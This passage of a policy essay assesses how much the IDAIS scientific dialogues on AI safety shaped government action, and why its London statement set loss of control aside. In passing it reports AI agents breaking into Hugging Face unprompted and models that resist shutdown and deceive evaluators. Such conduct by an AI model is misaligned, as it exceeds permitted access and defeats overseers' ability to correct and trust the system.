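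The Global Call's organisers list the Beijing statement among the precedents they want to build on, and credit "high-level Chinese and US Scientists" for their example of a red line on self-replication. This is a case of attributed adoption. It is also another case where the same people were involved in both efforts, since all four IDAIS conveners signed the Global Call, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Xue, Zeng and Robinson.

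The campaign drew signatories whom the dialogues had not reached, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Neither company appeared on the first four IDAIS signatory lists. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote California's SB 53, also signed, as did Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Both legislatures had passed these laws before the campaign began, so the signatures show that the lawmakers sympathised with the idea but are not evidence that it shaped the laws.

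The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line. Its examples range from nuclear command to child safety, a much wider range than the Beijing proposal covers. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked it for asking governments to agree only on "the broadest of guardrails". The organisers reply that red lines are the minimum that rival states can agree on, and that diplomats and scientists have to negotiate the definitions. That is a fair answer for a petition, but it means the campaign brought the Beijing proposal no closer to something a tester could measure.

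Governments were still discussing international red lines for AI as the Global Call's deadline approached. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for such red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). In late November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to agree on a framework within a year, perhaps starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). If states take the full year, they will agree on the framework about eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

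### The order of events

| Date | What happened | What the order can show |
|---|---|---|
| May–September 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists sign a one-sentence warning about extinction; Anthropic publishes its first scaling policy | Shared concern and company thresholds came before the dialogues |
| 31 October–2 November 2023 | The Oxford statement appears, then the Bletchley summit opens the next day | Too short a gap for the published text to have shaped the summit |
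| March–May 2024 | Beijing statement, then the Seoul summit | Influence on the ministers' wording is possible |
| July 2024 | The Chinese Communist Party's Third Plenum calls for a system to supervise AI safety | Influence is possible, but the party did not specify which risks it meant |
| 8–9 September 2024 | Venice ends; TC260 publishes its first framework a day later | The framework cannot be a response to the Venice statement, though it could owe something to Beijing |
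| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris | With the shared wording, influence is close to certain |
| 22–26 July 2025 | The Shanghai dialogue ends the day before China releases its global action plan | Too short a gap again |
| April–June 2026 | London dialogue, then the American order on frontier models | Influence is possible but unlikely |

The last row makes IDAIS look more influential than the dates support. Tsinghua AIR published the London text on 27 May 2026, six days after Trump had first planned to sign the order. American officials could have seen a copy earlier, but their draft order already included a review window before the text was published.

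The Oxford signatories may also have talked to officials before their statement came out. One stated purpose of their meeting was to "inform intergovernmental processes", according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The statement and the Bletchley Declaration use similar language. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the declaration on "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" beside IDAIS passages on misuse and loss of control. Because the two texts came out a day apart, a common vocabulary explains the similarity better than borrowing does. A later document that uses the same two categories could therefore have taken them from a source other than IDAIS.

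The proposals were not new either. On the day the Oxford statement came out, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, which gave advice on how to run such meetings. They suggested discussing a plan to license the largest training runs, test models before release and track computing clusters, and they credited similar measures to two papers from earlier that year. Heide went on to run the dialogues, so the organisers knew they were promoting existing ideas. A government that later required testing before release could easily have found the idea in the same papers.

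Other unofficial groups have also raised similar concerns in China. In IST's *Ahead of Beijing*, members of an American think tank describe speaking at forums in Shanghai and Beijing, where they presented a method for detecting early signs of loss of control, and talking privately with officials there. Officials who hear the same warning from several groups may not remember which one raised it first.

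### What unofficial talks have achieved before

The IDAIS signatories compare themselves with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons starting in 1957. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Guest and colleagues cite research suggesting that such international networks of experts helped promote arms control.

Pugwash also left the kind of evidence of influence that IDAIS lacks. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect secret nuclear tests. The proposal was specific and fairly new, and within months the Soviet government had taken it up in the test-ban talks. The treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests, which the stations were meant to detect, so even this success did not lead directly to working inspections.

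The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the hazards of genetic engineering, influenced policy faster. The US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines the following year. But the scientists at Asilomar ran the laboratories that did this research, and the agency paid for much of their work. Most IDAIS signatories have no control over a frontier developer, and no public funder could stop one by withholding a grant.

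Guest and colleagues admit these comparisons are loose. They did not search systematically for past events, and the literature on track II dialogues mostly concerns violent conflicts. Historians are also drawn to famous successes, so these cases are a poor guide to how often such meetings achieve anything.

Pugwash also had trouble with its reputation because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered biased towards communism. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. An American official today might avoid citing a statement written with scientists from Chinese state laboratories for the same reason. Guest and colleagues recommend not revealing who said what, partly because a good proposal can become controversial when people know its source.

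The lack of citations is only weak evidence against influence, since a dialogue that worked as intended might leave little evidence of it. But the same could be said of any dialogue, including one that achieved nothing. IDAIS may have had more influence than the record shows, but outsiders should credit it only with the influence that is documented.

### Criticisms of the dialogues

A common complaint is that the signatories do not speak for their governments, which is true of any track II dialogue. The two sides are also unequal. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than Americans. Those ties could give the Chinese participants' words more weight in Beijing but also limit what they can say. A Western reader can't easily tell whether a Chinese signature reflects the scientist's own view, official tolerance or both.

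Guest and colleagues argue that publishing the dialogues' results can show each country that experts in the other are worried too. Otherwise, both may neglect safety because they assume the other will not reciprocate. This is probably the most useful thing the statements do, and they can do it without offering new ideas. But it works only if officials read them, and there is little evidence that many in Washington have.

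Critics also complain that consensus wording hides disagreement. Futurism found the Venice statement detailed about remedies but "relatively vague" about the risks. The dispute over open models is a clearer example. Bengio and Fu both signed in Beijing and Venice, but in February 2025 Fu publicly challenged Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models openly, arguing that the transparency of open models makes problems easier to find. Five months later both signed the Shanghai statement. They misled no one, because people can agree that deceptive AI is dangerous and still disagree about open models. But readers would not learn of this disagreement from the joint signatures, and it matters a great deal for policy because many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

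A statement that recorded disagreements as well as agreements would be more useful to officials, but it might be harder to sign. A scientist can defend a vague joint text at home more easily than a list of points on which foreigners disagreed with the government's position.

The most serious criticism is that the meetings help companies look responsible while they keep racing to build stronger models. Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing, and the company signed the Global Call under its new name, Z.ai. It has kept releasing capable open-weight models but does not appear on METR's list of developers with a published safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI staff have also signed appeals while their employers train stronger models. A company can mention such a signature when a journalist asks about safety, even though signing requires almost nothing of the company.

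There are decent replies to this charge. People signed as individuals, and a researcher who disagrees with an employer's pace has few better ways to say so in public. A signature also gives critics something to quote back. No regulator is known to have treated a developer more leniently because an employee signed. Still, the charge would be much weaker if IDAIS asked signatories from industry to report each year on what their companies had done about the proposals. Guest and colleagues warned in 2023 that an organisation damages trust when it acts against the views its people expressed at a dialogue.

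They also worried that participants might pass on technical insights that help rivals build stronger models, or come away more excited about AI than frightened of it. There is no public evidence that this has happened at IDAIS, but it can't be ruled out because the discussions are private.

### Why London changed the subject

The Shanghai signatories were worried about AI systems escaping human control. Nine months later in London, the signatories wrote almost entirely about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and mentioned loss of control only in their closing warning.

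The London statement can be read as a retreat, because the signatories dropped their demand for safety cases just as evidence of misbehaving models was growing. Three months after the meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a criminal directing them. A government that had prepared only for the threats described in London would have been watching for malicious users instead. This focus also suits developers because it puts less blame on them.

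The signatories may instead have been looking for something Washington and Beijing could both accept. Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit in 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Both governments fear terrorists and attacks on power grids, and they can cooperate against these threats without admitting that their own laboratories are dangerous or letting in foreign inspectors. The London signatories also had good reason to think the cyber threat was urgent, since Anthropic had held back a version of Mythos that same month.

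Later government actions partly support this reading. The American order in June concentrated on hacking. In September Trump told the UN that Washington would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). It would have been very hard to persuade Washington to accept an international body to verify red lines, which the Shanghai signatories had requested.

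The Chinese government may have been easier to persuade than the signatories assumed. Xi called in July for keeping AI under human control, and two months later TC260 described models that resist shutdown and deceive evaluators. Chinese officials were evidently willing to discuss loss of control, so if the London signatories left it out for diplomatic reasons, they were probably concerned mainly about the US government's reaction.

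The search for common ground seems the better explanation for the change, though ordinary planning may account for part of it, since each meeting has had its own theme. The Safe AI Forum has not given up on verification. Seven months after the London meeting, it published a paper on how the United States and China could check each other's claims. But whatever the motive for the change, an official who reads only the latest statement will find a strong case for testing models before release and keeping them from criminals, and no request that developers prove they can control their models.
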